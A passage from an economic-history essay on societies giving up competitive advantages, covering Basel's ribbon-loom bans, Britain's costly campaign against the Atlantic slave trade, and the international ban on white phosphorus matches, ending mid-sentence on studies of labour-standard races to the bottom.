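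Basel's council also had little to lose if others took up the loom in response, beyond the lead it was trying to protect. It had never promised to abstain, and a general abstention would have benefited guild weavers whom it had already overruled. Other cities' restraint made using the loom more profitable for Basel, since every city that kept to the hand loom left it a larger share of the market. Topkaya and colleagues count bans in Krefeld, Lyon and Saint-Étienne among Basel's advantages. Krefeld is a doubtful example, because Burghartz names it beside Basel as one of the towns that took over the mass market from the Italians.

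By 1749, 64 years after the first edict, Prussia had almost nothing left to gain from continued restraint. Swiss and Dutch weavers had already taken the customers that the ban was meant to keep. These losses were visible in the shops and were a direct result of competitive selection. The emperor was also in no position to punish a king who had just taken Silesia from the Habsburgs.

Producers who kept using the old loom did badly. *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400–1800* records the decline of guild ribbon-making in Augsburg, whose masters had won the second edict. Cologne lost its lead in German silk to Krefeld in the late seventeenth century, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Manufacturing Silk*. Cologne's decline began before it prohibited the loom in 1676, so the prohibition can be only part of the reason.

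### Whose restraint it was

Marx presents the conflict as workers revolting against a machine, which describes the London riots reasonably well. But in Basel and Augsburg the opposition came from guild craftsmen with legal privileges to defend, and historians disagree about how much sympathy guilds deserve.

On the favourable view, guilds did useful work that nobody else did. Epstein, in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998), argues that they passed on skills through apprenticeship and spread new techniques through travelling workers. A guild that kept out a machine might therefore have been protecting a system of training as well as its members' living. Their living was certainly under threat. Burghartz finds that many of Basel's townspeople gained hardly any purchasing power during the eighteenth century, and some became poorer, while the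 big merchants and manufacturers grew rich.

Ogilvie thinks that guilds mainly protected their members' incomes by overcharging customers, underpaying employees and excluding competitors. In her view, this came at the expense of women, labourers and migrants, and guilds lasted for centuries because it suited powerful people. She counts Pfister among the scholars who defend guilds, partly because he argued that they helped to control quality. The guilds complained that mill-made ribbon was poorly made, but Basel went on selling it for two hundred years, so buyers evidently thought better of it than the guilds did.

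Nobody can cleanly separate the two motives, since a master's livelihood was his protected income. Under an effective ban, buyers would have paid more for ribbon, and thousands of country people around Basel, most of them with too little land to live on, would have lost work that the guilds had never offered them. Ogilvie therefore has the stronger argument about ribbons, even though the hand weavers' distress was real. A successful ban would have shown that a society can resist competition, but not that doing so made it better off.

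Some guild restrictions survived in Basel, within the same export industry. The silk dyers kept the merchants out of their trade, although manufacturers sent much of their yarn to Zurich, Bern or even Holland, complaining that local dyers could not produce the fashionable reds. In 1745 the council confirmed the dyers' monopoly. The rules later allowed each master more workers and gave manufacturers a say in prices. Burghartz knows of no further complaints from the second half of the century.

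## Britain's suppression of the Atlantic slave trade

Britain, the strongest naval power in the world, gave up the profitable Atlantic slave trade, then spent sixty years trying to persuade, bribe and force other countries to give it up too. This was close to the opposite of what happened in Basel, which could go on weaving cheap ribbon because nobody strong enough to punish it had much reason to do so.

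For more than three centuries, European and American traders shipped captive Africans across the Atlantic and sold them to colonists, who forced many of them to grow sugar. In 1807 Parliament forbade British subjects to take part in this trade, closed the British West Indies to new captives and barred foreign slave ships from British ports. Denmark had already given up its own much smaller trade, and the United States banned the import of captives from 1808. Slavery itself remained legal in the British colonies until the 1830s.

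### The business Britain gave up

The British slave trade was at its most successful when Parliament stopped it. Kaufmann and Pape report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies made 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were still rising. West Indian sugar was worth about 4 percent of British national income, and the planters relied on the slave trade for new workers.

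Kaufmann and Pape, who are political scientists, estimate that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, as well as about 5,000 lives. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. By comparison, the development aid that rich countries gave without commercial strings between 1975 and 1996 averaged 0.23 percent of their national product. The cost breaks down like this:

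| Source of loss | Percent of national income (yearly average, 1808–67) |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
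| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

The rows add up to 1.95, but Kaufmann and Pape print a total of 1.78, which is the sum without the exports to West Africa. They do not explain the difference. They may have left out that row to avoid counting the exports twice, since slave traders bought many of them. Both totals are a little under 2 percent.

Only the first two rows, 0.14 percent together, are money the government paid out. The rest of the total is an estimate of what Britons would have earned or saved if the trade had continued. In 2024, the historian Alan Lester wrote about a campaign for a memorial to the navy's West Africa Squadron. He found the campaign's supporters quoting the full 2 percent as the cost of the squadron alone, which is about forty times too high.

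Forgone income is the right thing to count when asking whether competition decides what societies do, because it is the advantage Britain gave up. It is also the least certain part of the estimate, since it depends on how much British merchants would have traded without the ban and on what they did instead. A Liverpool shipowner who left the slave trade could still use his ships elsewhere, and whatever he earned with them has to be subtracted from the loss. The figure of 5,000 deaths is also uncertain. The memorial's supporters count 1,587 dead sailors, while Kaufmann and Pape include soldiers and officials in West Africa, where most deaths were from disease. Their economic estimate covers only people in Britain, so it leaves out the value of abolition to Africans.

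Britons knew roughly what they were giving up. In 1789 a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers told Parliament that they expected to lose exports to Africa but still wanted the slave trade abolished. The trade's defenders publicized the likely losses. If anything, the abolitionists were too hopeful, because they expected other countries to follow Britain's example quickly, which did not happen.

### Rivals take the sugar market

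British colonies made more than half of the world's sugar in 1805, 55 percent, but only 15 percent by 1850. They went from making 55 tons for every 45 made elsewhere to making 15 for every 85, so the ratio shrank by a factor of about 6.9. Dividing the natural logarithm of 6.9, about 1.94, by 45 years shows that rivals' production grew faster than Britain's by an average of about 4.3 percentage points a year.

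Most of the gap came from the rivals' expansion. Kaufmann and Pape report that British West Indian output fell by nearly a quarter in the first 35 years after abolition, or about 0.8 percent a year. Output in the competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent, or about 3.2 percent a year. Cuba and Brazil were still importing enslaved Africans, and their planters could clear new land as fast as they could buy people to work it.

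Abolition was not the only cause. Britain's share in 1805 was unusually high because the Haitian Revolution, which began in 1791, had taken the richest French sugar colony out of the market. The older British islands had been growing cane for well over a century and had little fresh soil left. Emancipation in the 1830s was a second restraint, and it raised the planters' costs again. But a tariff protected British colonial sugar in its home market until 1846, which must have kept the share higher than it would otherwise have been. The 4.3 points therefore measure the combined pressure on British planters, and the part due to slave labour alone could be much smaller.

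The planters' ruin did not bring down the British economy. Sugar was a large industry, but Britain had several larger ones. A Gresham College lecture (2023) reproduces figures for 1805 by the historians David Eltis and Stanley Engerman, in which West Indian sugar added £5.4 million of value to the economy, compared with £14.7 million for iron, £12.8 million for woollens and £10.5 million for cotton textiles.

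The cost also did not compound, because abolition took 1.8 percent off Britain's income, not 1.8 points off its annual growth. If it had slowed growth by that much, the economy of 1867 would have been about a third of the size it could have been, and a rival would probably have replaced Britain as the leading power. Competitive selection acted with full force on the planters but hardly affected the state that had imposed abolition on them.

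### Search treaties and patrols

Enforcement was easy at first because until 1815 Britain was at war with nearly all the other slave-trading nations and could lawfully stop their ships. According to Hurst Publishers' *Remembering Abolition*, the abolitionist lawyer James Stephen had persuaded the prime minister, William Pitt, that a ban would give Britain a claim to search ships on the Atlantic, which it could use against France.

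Britain lost its wartime right to search foreign ships when peace came. In 1814 abolitionists collected a record 750,000 signatures to make the government press for a general ban in the peace talks at Vienna, but the resulting declaration condemned the trade and was not binding. The navy tried to keep searching foreign ships. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), a study of the campaign against the trade to Brazil, describes how a British court stopped it in 1817. In the case of a French ship, the *Louis*, Sir William Scott ruled that no right of search existed in peacetime, and that Britain could not free Africans by "trampling on the independence of other states in Europe".

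Britain therefore had to buy or negotiate the right from one country after another. Most of the slave-trading states had agreed in principle to end the trade by 1826, but that promise required little of them. British diplomats also wanted a mutual right for each navy to search the other's merchant ships, a joint court to try the ships they seized, and power to condemn a ship that was plainly fitted out for slaving even if it carried no captives. Britain secured some of this with side payments, which by 1853 had reached about £1.1 million to Spain and £2.9 million to Portugal.

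The joint courts, called Courts of Mixed Commission, had a judge from each country and sat at Freetown in Sierra Leone, Havana, Rio de Janeiro and several other ports. They condemned more than 600 ships and released nearly 80,000 people. But a captured slaver had a fair chance of acquittal if the Brazilian judge heard his case.

Slave ship captains soon learned the gaps in the treaties. The early treaties let the navy seize a ship only if it had captives on board, so a slaver could wait off the African coast with shackles, extra water casks and a hold full of rice without being seized. Captains who saw a cruiser coming sometimes threw captives into the sea to destroy the evidence. In 1835 Spain agreed that slaving equipment would be enough to condemn a ship. Portugal had allowed searches only north of the equator, and much of the trade to Brazil ran south of it.

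Changing flags was the simplest way for slavers to evade the British navy. A treaty with Spain gave the navy no power over a ship flying Portuguese colours, so slavers switched to whichever flag was still safe, or forged papers for it. This leakage meant that each new treaty shifted the traffic without reducing it much. The American flag was often the safest, because the United States refused to let British officers search its ships until 1862 and did little policing itself. France agreed to mutual search in 1831, but French anger at British seizures led to the agreement's suspension in 1845. Both governments suspected Britain of using the slave trade as an excuse to police the oceans, and a dispute over searches caused a war scare between Britain and the United States in 1841.

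Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, lost patience with Portugal at the end of the 1830s. In 1839 Parliament authorized the navy to seize Portuguese slavers without a treaty, over the objection of the Duke of Wellington, who feared "universal war" with the other maritime nations. Captain Joseph Denman blockaded a slaving station at Gallinas, on the West African coast, took fifteen ships, freed about 800 people and burned the sheds where dealers held them. The new methods noticeably reduced the trade to Brazil until 1842. Then the government's own lawyers withdrew their support for raids like Denman's, and one of the slave dealers sued him for damages. Denman won, but the case took six years and discouraged other officers from similar raids.

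Meanwhile the patrols grew. Fewer than ten ships usually patrolled off West Africa before 1835, about fifteen from then until 1843, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. Eltis, whom Lester quotes, estimates that the effort used about 15 percent of British warships in commission and nearly 10 percent of naval manpower in the mid-1840s.

Britain's efforts still did not end the trade. Slavers carried about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850, an average of 525,000 per decade, compared with 771,000 in the 1790s. The naval historian Christopher Lloyd, cited in *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, thought that the navy stopped only about 10 percent of the traffic.

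Capturing 10 percent of voyages deterred few people because the trade could remain profitable despite the losses. If a trader lost his whole outlay when the navy caught him but faced no other penalty, he would break even by earning 11 percent on each successful voyage. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament after William Wilberforce, quoted a saying among customs officers that nobody could suppress a smuggling trade that earned more than 30 percent. To eliminate a 30 percent profit, the navy would have had to catch about 23 percent of voyages, more than twice as many as it did. Traders also bought insurance against capture and used old, slow ships as decoys, so a single seizure rarely ruined anyone.

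### The British market opens to slave-grown sugar

Meanwhile, a tariff on foreign sugar kept slave-grown sugar out of the British market. The tariff had long existed to favour colonial producers, not to oppose slavery, but after emancipation it worked as a trade measure against Cuban and Brazilian planters. Between 1835 and 1846 it cost British consumers at least £5 million a year.

Many abolitionists believed in free trade and wanted cheaper bread for the poor. But when the Whig government proposed in 1841 to equalize the duties on foreign and colonial sugar, most of them defended the higher tariff on foreign sugar. Thirty-three Whig members of Parliament deserted their party, and the government fell. Parliament equalized the duties five years later. Sugar production and the demand for slaves then rose sharply in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000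 people a year from West Africa, close to the peak of the 1780s.

In the late 1840s, Britain was paying for thirty warships to stop enslaved people from being taken to the plantations, while also buying the sugar that made it profitable to send them there. The patrols slightly increased the chance of detection, but the open sugar market greatly increased the gain from defecting.

### Brazil and Cuba stop importing people

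Brazil had promised to end the trade in a treaty of 1826, as one condition of British recognition of its independence, and had made the trade a crime in 1831. Hardly anyone enforced the law. Planters and merchants dominated Brazilian politics, and slaves worked on plantations and as porters, dockers and servants in every city. When Brazil announced in 1845 that some of Britain's treaty rights had expired, Parliament responded with the Aberdeen Act. The act relied on a clause in the 1826 treaty that treated slaving as piracy, and it let the navy seize Brazilian slavers and British courts try them. The British government's lawyers came to doubt that the act was legal.

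Palmerston made full use of the act in 1849 and 1850, after the end of the blockade of Buenos Aires freed ships to enforce it. By June 1850 British warships were entering Brazilian harbours, burning slave ships and exchanging fire with a fort at Paranaguá. On 8 July most of the Chamber of Deputies wanted to resist, but three days later the Council of State, chaired by the emperor, decided to give way. Brazil passed a new law in September, and within about three years the slave trade there had virtually ended.

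*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that British pressure on Brazil to end its slave trade succeeded in 1850, after failing for twenty years, largely because Brazil had changed, whereas a popular account credits a British gunboat alone. Brazil had spent the 1830s in provincial revolts and did not have a government strong enough to enforce a ban until the late 1840s. Planters had fallen deeply into debt to the slave dealers, many of them Portuguese, and had less reason to protect them. Brazil's council also feared a ruinous blockade, a slave revolt and having Britain as an enemy in a coming war with Argentina. British force determined when Brazil acted, but Brazilian officials enforced the ban on shore year after year, which the navy could not have done.

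Both parts of that account fit the incentives. For decades Britain had tried to punish slave-ship captains, who were hard to deter because they were numerous, mobile and insured. In 1850 it threatened the Brazilian government, which had a coastline and a treasury at risk and could use its own police against the trade.

Britain could not use naval force against every country. In 1858 its ships began seizing slave ships in Cuban waters, but they stopped when the American reaction raised fears that the United States might take Cuba. American opposition remained an obstacle until 1862, when Washington agreed to mutual search during the Civil War. Cuba, a Spanish colony, banned further slave imports in 1867. The number of enslaved people carried across the Atlantic fell from about 435,000 in the 1840s to about 179,000 in the 1850s, and to about 53,000 between 1861 and 1867.

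How much Britain contributed to ending the trade depends on what one counts. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80 percent of it, because they include the bans that Brazil and Cuba adopted under British pressure. According to Lester, Eltis thinks the squadron achieved little before 1850 and succeeded afterwards only because the buyers withdrew. These views are compatible, because the patrols alone failed and British threats against the importing governments ended much of the trade that the patrols had not stopped.

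### Why Britain did it

If the slave colonies were already failing in 1807, Britain gave up little by abolishing the trade, and the case is not evidence that a society can resist competition. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the West Indian economy was in decline, that British industry no longer needed it, and that moral outrage covered an economic motive. He called the abolitionist campaign "one of the greatest propaganda movements of all time".

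The best-known reply to Williams came from Drescher (1977), who argued in *Econocide* that British slavery was at the height of its potential and that a mobilized public forced the government to act against the country's economic interest. Trade and production figures support him. In 1805 slave imports were near their peak and sugar production had reached a record, and the West Indies' share of British overseas trade was at its highest in 1803–07. After a decade of debate, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books judged that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis, but complained that he did not clearly separate the colonies' profits from the weaknesses of their lopsided economies. Kaufmann and Pape call the decline thesis discredited, which is probably a little too strong, since Petley dates the planters' difficulties from the 1780s and finds that newer research has begun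 to re-examine their decline.

Williams has a better case on emancipation in 1833, because sugar prices had fallen by then and many planters were in financial trouble. But the 1807 ban on the slave trade partly caused that trouble, so the trouble cannot explain the ban.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's willingness to bear these costs to religion. The core of the antislavery movement was the Dissenters, Protestants outside the established Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Many of them saw slavery as part of a corrupt order that also included the aristocracy and the Church, which denied them public offices and university places. They feared that God would punish the whole nation for it. Their concern for Africans was real but also condescending, and Kaufmann and Pape doubt that it would have been enough by itself. They argue that people accepted the costs because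 they believed they were saving England.

The committed abolitionists, whom their opponents mockingly called the Saints, had only about thirty votes in the House of Commons, but their popular support was much wider. In 1791–92 they presented petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the adult men in the country. The French Revolution then frightened conservatives away from every kind of reform, and abolition bills failed narrowly six times between 1795 and 1805. The abolitionists succeeded under a new government in 1806–07, when the ruling class wanted to look responsive to the public and found abolition less threatening than giving more people the vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate, usually more than the gap between the two main parties, so neither party could safely offend them. Kaufmann and Pape call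 such a bargain a "saintly logroll", in which politicians accept a moral minority's programme to gain power or legitimacy but can't count on its votes for anything else.

Lester concludes from this that British anti-slavery was mostly self-interest. The politicians' motives were certainly mixed, but they could win votes by opposing slavery only because a large block of voters cared more about it than about cheap sugar or lower taxes. An explanation of British anti-slavery has to account for that preference.

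Revolts by enslaved people also changed politicians' calculations. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan 2024), a draft paper, studies votes in Parliament on the abolition of slavery itself. MPs were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their town's residents owned slaves in colonies that had seen revolts. Leon-Ablan puts the effect at 37 to 43 votes in a sample of 192 constituencies. He argues that after a large revolt in Jamaica, the price of slaves fell and the cost of soldiers and police rose, so owners became readier to exchange their claims for compensation. The compensation came to £20 million, about 5 percent of a year's national output, and all of it went to the owners. This helps to explain the abolition of slavery in 1833 better than the ban on the trade in 1807. Emancipation gained support because slavery had become less profitable,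 so it is weaker evidence than the earlier ban that societies can resist competition.

A wish to handicap competitors does not seem to explain why Britain kept going through decades of failure. West Indian planters did favour strong action against foreign slavers for that reason, once they had lost their own supply of slaves. But by the late 1830s they had little influence, and most other Britons would have gained from cheaper foreign sugar.

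In 1850 William Hutt, a free trader, asked the Commons to end the patrols by withdrawing the ships from Africa and giving up the treaties. He lost by 232 votes to 154. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan analysed the votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main factor behind support, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The 1850 vote also split by party. Liberal Whigs backed the patrols by 176 to 48, while Protectionists, the Conservatives who wanted to keep tariffs, opposed them by 89 to 33. Palmerston and the prime minister, Lord John Russell, had threatened to resign if they lost, so some Whigs may have been voting to save their government. Principle probably mattered most among the members who had least to gain from keeping the government in office.

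Kaufmann and Pape also suggest that the lack of partners may have strengthened Britain's resolve. Members of a joint effort tend to ask whether they are doing more than their share, while a country acting alone can treat the burden as proof of its virtue. By the 1840s, British politicians were arguing that national prestige depended on ending the slave trade. This explanation is hard to test with one case.

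Britain could also accept a small loss of income without a rival exploiting it to threaten the country, because its navy had destroyed the combined French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar in 1805, sixteen months before the ban passed. Denmark had passed its own ban but could not send warships into other countries' harbours. British power was enough to force Portugal and Brazil to comply, but Britain backed down each time it confronted France or the United States. Those two countries changed course for their own reasons, France during the revolution of 1848 and the United States during its Civil War. The restraint therefore depended on one leading state, which could impose it on weak countries but could not extend it to strong ones until their own politics allowed it.

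### What replaced slave labour

Britain freed the slaves in its colonies in stages. The act of 1833 turned them into "apprentices", who still had to work for their former owners for several years. Parliament ended apprenticeship in 1838 after another wave of petitions. Planters then looked for other workers they could hold to a contract, and brought in large numbers of indentured labourers from India for fixed terms.

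Lester describes how Britain also used the "liberated" Africans whom its navy had rescued. The act of 1807 allowed officials to enlist them in the armed forces or apprentice them for up to fourteen years without their consent. At least 8,000 went into the army or navy. In Sierra Leone, officials assigned at least 75,000 to masters and mistresses, mostly as farm workers and servants. They later shipped about 15,000 from there to the West Indies to fill the labour shortage that emancipation had created. In Cuba and Brazil, buyers traded rescued people much like slaves. None of those whom the navy landed on St Helena got home. A few rescued people did well, including Samuel Ajayi Crowther, who became the first Anglican bishop of West Africa.

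Elsewhere, the end of the ocean trade reduced slavery but also shifted where it took place. Dealers in Brazil, Cuba and the United States sold more people domestically. In West Africa, owners who could no longer export captives put many of them to work producing palm oil for European soap and machinery. Slavery lasted until 1886 in Cuba and 1888 in Brazil.

These substitutes affect how strong the case is as evidence. Indentured workers gave planters a legal and fairly cheap alternative, so forgoing slaves cost them less as the century went on, and the ban was easier to keep after 1867 than in 1807. Still, Britain had kept the ban for decades at a real loss before the substitutes arrived, and the Atlantic trade has not revived in more than 150 years.

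Forced labour has proved much harder to end than the shipping of slaves, because employers can hold people through debt, threats or confiscated papers without claiming to own them, and naval patrols cannot detect it on land. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, most of them working for private employers.

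## White phosphorus matches and the first labour treaties

By the early twentieth century, match-makers could stop using white phosphorus, which rotted their workers' jaws, with less than a 5 percent increase in costs. Britain had given up far more when it left the slave trade, and a ban on phosphorus matches didn't need a navy to enforce it. Yet China did not join an international treaty against these matches until 1923, 51 years after Finland introduced the first national ban. Much of the delay came from the fear that a country or firm acting alone would lose trade to competitors that kept using white phosphorus.

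### Cheap matches and phossy jaw

The paste on an ordinary match contained around 5 percent white phosphorus, also called yellow phosphorus, which ignites so easily that the match lit on any rough surface. Safety matches avoided the danger by using red phosphorus, a harmless form, on the side of the box. But red phosphorus cost more because manufacturers made it by baking white phosphorus. A safety match was also little use without its box. In *Report on the Manufacture of Matches*, a survey for the socialist Fabian Society, Wood (1902) reported that British match factories used 60 tons of white phosphorus a year and less than 4 tons of red.

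Most of the exposed workers were women and girls. They breathed the fumes and carried particles to their mouths on their hands. The poison usually seemed to enter through a decayed tooth, although Ward's *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (1926) records that doctors disagreed about the exact cause. The gums swelled, teeth fell out and the jawbone slowly died, draining pus into the mouth or out through the neck. Surgeons often had to remove the jaw. Doctors named the disease phosphorus necrosis, and workers called it phossy jaw. Fischer's short medical history of the disease puts mortality as high as 40 percent. In Britain, 19 of the 105 people with recorded cases between 1880 and 1900 died.

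Governments tried for decades to make the work safe without banning white phosphorus. They required fans, washrooms, dental inspections and separate workshops. Some also limited the share of phosphorus in the paste, but many manufacturers broke the law. John Andrews, who investigated the American industry for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1910), concluded that such rules had improved conditions everywhere but had never eliminated the disease. British cases dropped from 21 in 1898 to 4 in 1901, but official counts of this kind were probably too low. Austrian law required employers to report cases, yet most stayed hidden.

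Many Americans thought the serious form of the disease had died out twenty years earlier. Andrews visited workers from three factories in their homes and found 82 cases, about half of them from one modern, well-run plant. Employers did not have to pay extra for the danger, and more than half of the women earned under $6 a week. Many workers did not know about the danger, and the managers of one factory had gone five years without suspecting it.

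### The cost of going first

In France the state owned the whole match industry and had to compensate sick workers out of its profits. It told its experts to find a replacement for white phosphorus, and they found phosphorus sesquisulphide, which does not cause the disease and still makes matches that strike on any surface. The state quickly adopted it and banned white phosphorus in 1897. The decision was easy because the state paid for both the matches and the injuries and had no domestic competitor.

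An American company also put thousands of boxes of sesquisulphide matches on the market. Buyers who had never heard of phossy jaw saw only a slightly more expensive match, and the company stopped making them. Its president estimated the extra expense at less than 5 percent. American match-makers spent about $4.4 million on wages and materials in 1905, so the whole industry could have switched for roughly $220,000 a year. That was a negligible sum for the country, but a single firm could not raise its price without losing customers to its competitors.

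American match firms mainly feared competition from each other, because the United States made nearly all the matches it used and exported very few. European match-makers also worried about foreign competitors. Belgian manufacturers said in 1895 that they wanted a ban as soon as other countries would do the same. Wood judged that a British ban was "not desirable at present, unless by international arrangement". Britain exported many matches to the tropics, where safety matches were said to spoil, and customers at home insisted on matches that lit anywhere.

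Several governments acted against white phosphorus matches before the Bern Convention, the international ban of 1906. The last column of this table gives the year in which each country signed or joined the convention.

| Country | Its own measure | Bern Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Ban, 1872 | 1921 |
| Denmark | Ban, 1874 | 1906 |
| Russia | Special tax, 1892, doubled in 1905 | Never |
| France | Ban, 1897 | 1906 |
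| Switzerland | Ban, 1898 | 1906 |
| Netherlands | Ban, 1901 | 1906 |
| Sweden | Ban at home, exports allowed | 1920 |
| Britain | Ban passed in 1908, in force from 1910 | 1908 |
| United States | Prohibitive tax, 1912 | Never |

Finland and Denmark had no further cases in the 35 years after their bans. Russia's tax worked almost as well as a ban, and by 1906 only one Russian match in fifty contained white phosphorus. Sweden protected its consumers but not its workers, because its factories could still make white phosphorus matches for export. Sweden and Norway together supplied 64 percent of American match imports in 1907, although the trade figures do not separate white phosphorus matches from safe ones.

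### The Bern Convention

The International Association for Labour Legislation, a private body of reformers founded in Paris in 1900, organized the effort to bind everyone at once. It collected research on working conditions and lobbied for common standards. In May 1905, a conference in Bern drafted two agreements, one against white phosphorus in matches and the other against night work by women. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Final Act of the Conference on the protection of workmen* lists both. Germany, Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed the phosphorus treaty on 26 September 1906.

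The treaty has only six articles, and its text is in the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909). Each party had to prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches on its territory, and send the others its laws on the subject and reports on how it applied them. The treaty provided no inspectors, court or penalty. It applied to colonies only if the governing country gave notice to include them. Parties could not withdraw for the first five years, and after that they had to give a year's notice.

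The import ban made up for much of this weakness. If a neighbour cheated, a party could use its own customs officers to keep the neighbour's matches out of its shops. It had to rely on the others' honesty only where its exporters competed with theirs in third countries. The ban also closed seven markets to manufacturers in countries that had not signed, and more with each new party. Governments later used a similar trade measure against countries outside the ozone treaty.

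Britain was the most important country not to sign in 1906. The home secretary, Herbert Gladstone, confirmed in Hansard (1906) that the government had instructed its delegates not to sign, and said that its reasons were too long for a parliamentary answer. The most likely reason is the tropical trade that worried Wood. Two years later, regulation had still not eliminated the disease. Parliament banned the manufacture and import of white phosphorus matches, and Britain joined the treaty for the United Kingdom but not for its colonies. The British ban took effect in January 1910, almost four years before the treaty required Britain to have one. British ministers therefore seem to have valued the treaty mainly as assurance that their continental rivals had made the same sacrifice.

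The treaty came into force in 1912, and eleven states had joined by the outbreak of war in 1914. In 1919 the first International Labour Conference, meeting in Washington, recommended that all its members join. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) credits this recommendation with bringing in thirteen more countries. These included India, which joined in December 1919, Japan in October 1921 and China in December 1923. Each of the three had five years after joining before its obligations began. Verdragenbank's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 48 parties, two of which no longer exist as states, and no withdrawals.

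### The American tax

The United States never joined. The states made most factory law, and a state acting on its own to ban white phosphorus would have put its match factories at a disadvantage to those in other states. No state did so. In one state that Andrews visited, the chief factory inspector did not know his territory had two match factories.

The Diamond Match Company, the largest producer, owned the American rights to sesquisulphide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the patent's owner had promised in writing to let rivals use it on equal terms if the law prohibited white phosphorus. Two other large makers said they would welcome a uniform law. President William Howard Taft then publicly asked Diamond to give up the patent, and it did so on 28 January 1911, according to Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017). Ward calls this generous,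 but it was also in Diamond's interest, because the company had shown that it could make safe matches but could not sell them against cheaper poisonous ones. Releasing the patent removed the strongest objection to a law, that it would make every other manufacturer dependent on Diamond.

In 1912 Congress put a tax of two cents on every hundred white phosphorus matches, payable from July 1913, and banned their import and export. The tax was far larger than any saving from using white phosphorus, so the gain from defecting was negative unless a manufacturer could also evade the tax. Evasion was difficult. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996), a journal article, describes how officials inspected factories and soon had a quick chemical test to tell white phosphorus from its safe replacements. American firms stopped making the poisonous matches.

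### How much the substitute explains

If sesquisulphide made white phosphorus obsolete, the treaty had little to restrain. The timing of the bans gives this view some support. Only Finland and Denmark had banned white phosphorus outright before the French discovery, and most of western Europe did so within about ten years after it. Wood's opposition to a British ban also depended on technology, since he would have supported one if the new composition used by Bryant and May, a large London manufacturer, could withstand tropical climates.

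Bryant and May had stopped using white phosphorus without a ban, though not entirely voluntarily. Wood noticed that British firms had developed non-poisonous matches only after the government imposed strict rules on factories that used the poison. Bryant and May's managing director wrote in 1901 that the firm had not used white phosphorus for nearly ten months. The firm kept the composition of its new matches secret, and Wood believed that nobody in Britain made sesquisulphide matches. But the *Chronology of the global match industry* records that Bryant and May bought the French inventors' patent rights in 1900, so the secret was probably sesquisulphide.

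The American experience is better evidence, because there the safe substitute competed with white phosphorus without such rules, and lost. A cost difference of less than 5 percent was enough to keep a known poison in use for years. The substitute made a ban cheap, but firms adopted it only when a law made them. Finland and Denmark had also kept their bans for a quarter of a century without the substitute, which meant giving up the more convenient match.

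White phosphorus remained legal for other purposes, where some of the harm recurred. In 1925 three of the 57 American fireworks factories listed in the latest census were using it, and government investigators found phossy jaw among workers at these plants and at one that prepared the phosphorus. The United States had also used 1,006 tons in smoke screens, incendiaries and other munitions by the armistice of 1918. Nobody had asked governments to give up these military uses, and the safe substitute used in match-heads could not replace white phosphorus in munitions.

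### Hours of work

The Washington conference that promoted the match treaty also adopted its own convention limiting industrial work to eight hours a day and forty-eight hours a week. The hours convention fared much worse than the match treaty. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States never ratified it, and France and Italy ratified only on condition that other leading industrial countries did so too. Each government had a sensible reason to wait for its competitors, so most of the large industrial powers were not bound by it.

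Shorter hours cost far more than safer matches. In *Riding the Wave of Trade*, a study of labour law before the First World War, Huberman and Meissner (2009) estimate that ending women's night work would have reduced the labour used in the textile industry by about 10 percent. Manufacturers could not replace those hours with a substitute, as they could white phosphorus. Cheating was also harder to detect. An inspector can test a match long after it has left the factory, but customs officers cannot tell from a bolt of cloth how long the weaver worked, so they cannot stop illegally made cloth at the border.

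Competition had already weakened some limits on working hours. In 1889 Finland restricted children aged 12 to 14 to six and a half hours a day. Two years later, after its exporters complained of losing ground to foreign rivals, it raised the limit to eight and a half. Sweden then lengthened the day for 13-year-olds from six hours to ten. Finland kept its ban on white phosphorus throughout, but that ban was less expensive than the limit on hours. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck thought his country could set a normal working day by itself only if it had a Chinese wall around it and no need of trade.

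However, a high cost did not always prevent agreement. Seven countries, including Belgium, Sweden and Bulgaria, prohibited night work by women in 1909 alone, according to Huberman and Meissner's list of laws. This was a few years after the Bern conference drafted a treaty on the subject. The list does not establish that the treaty caused these laws, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Countries may accept a considerable cost if enough of their competitors accept it at the same time.

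### Did trade drag standards down?

All these negotiations arose from fear of what is now called a race to the bottom, in which one country weakens its protection of workers to win trade, its competitors do the same to keep up, and everyone ends up with lower standards and no advantage. Examples like Finland's show that this can happen. Two statistical studies test whether it was common.

Huberman and Meissner examine 17 countries from 1881 to 1913 and five kinds of law: factory inspection, a minimum working age of 12, a ban on women's night work, an 11-hour limit on women's days, and compensation for accidents. Using every pair of countries in every year, they test whether one country was more likely to adopt a law that the other already had when the two traded heavily. They measure trade by how much more expensive it was for the two countries to trade with each other than within their own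 borders, and they control for income, population, voter turnout and other differences.

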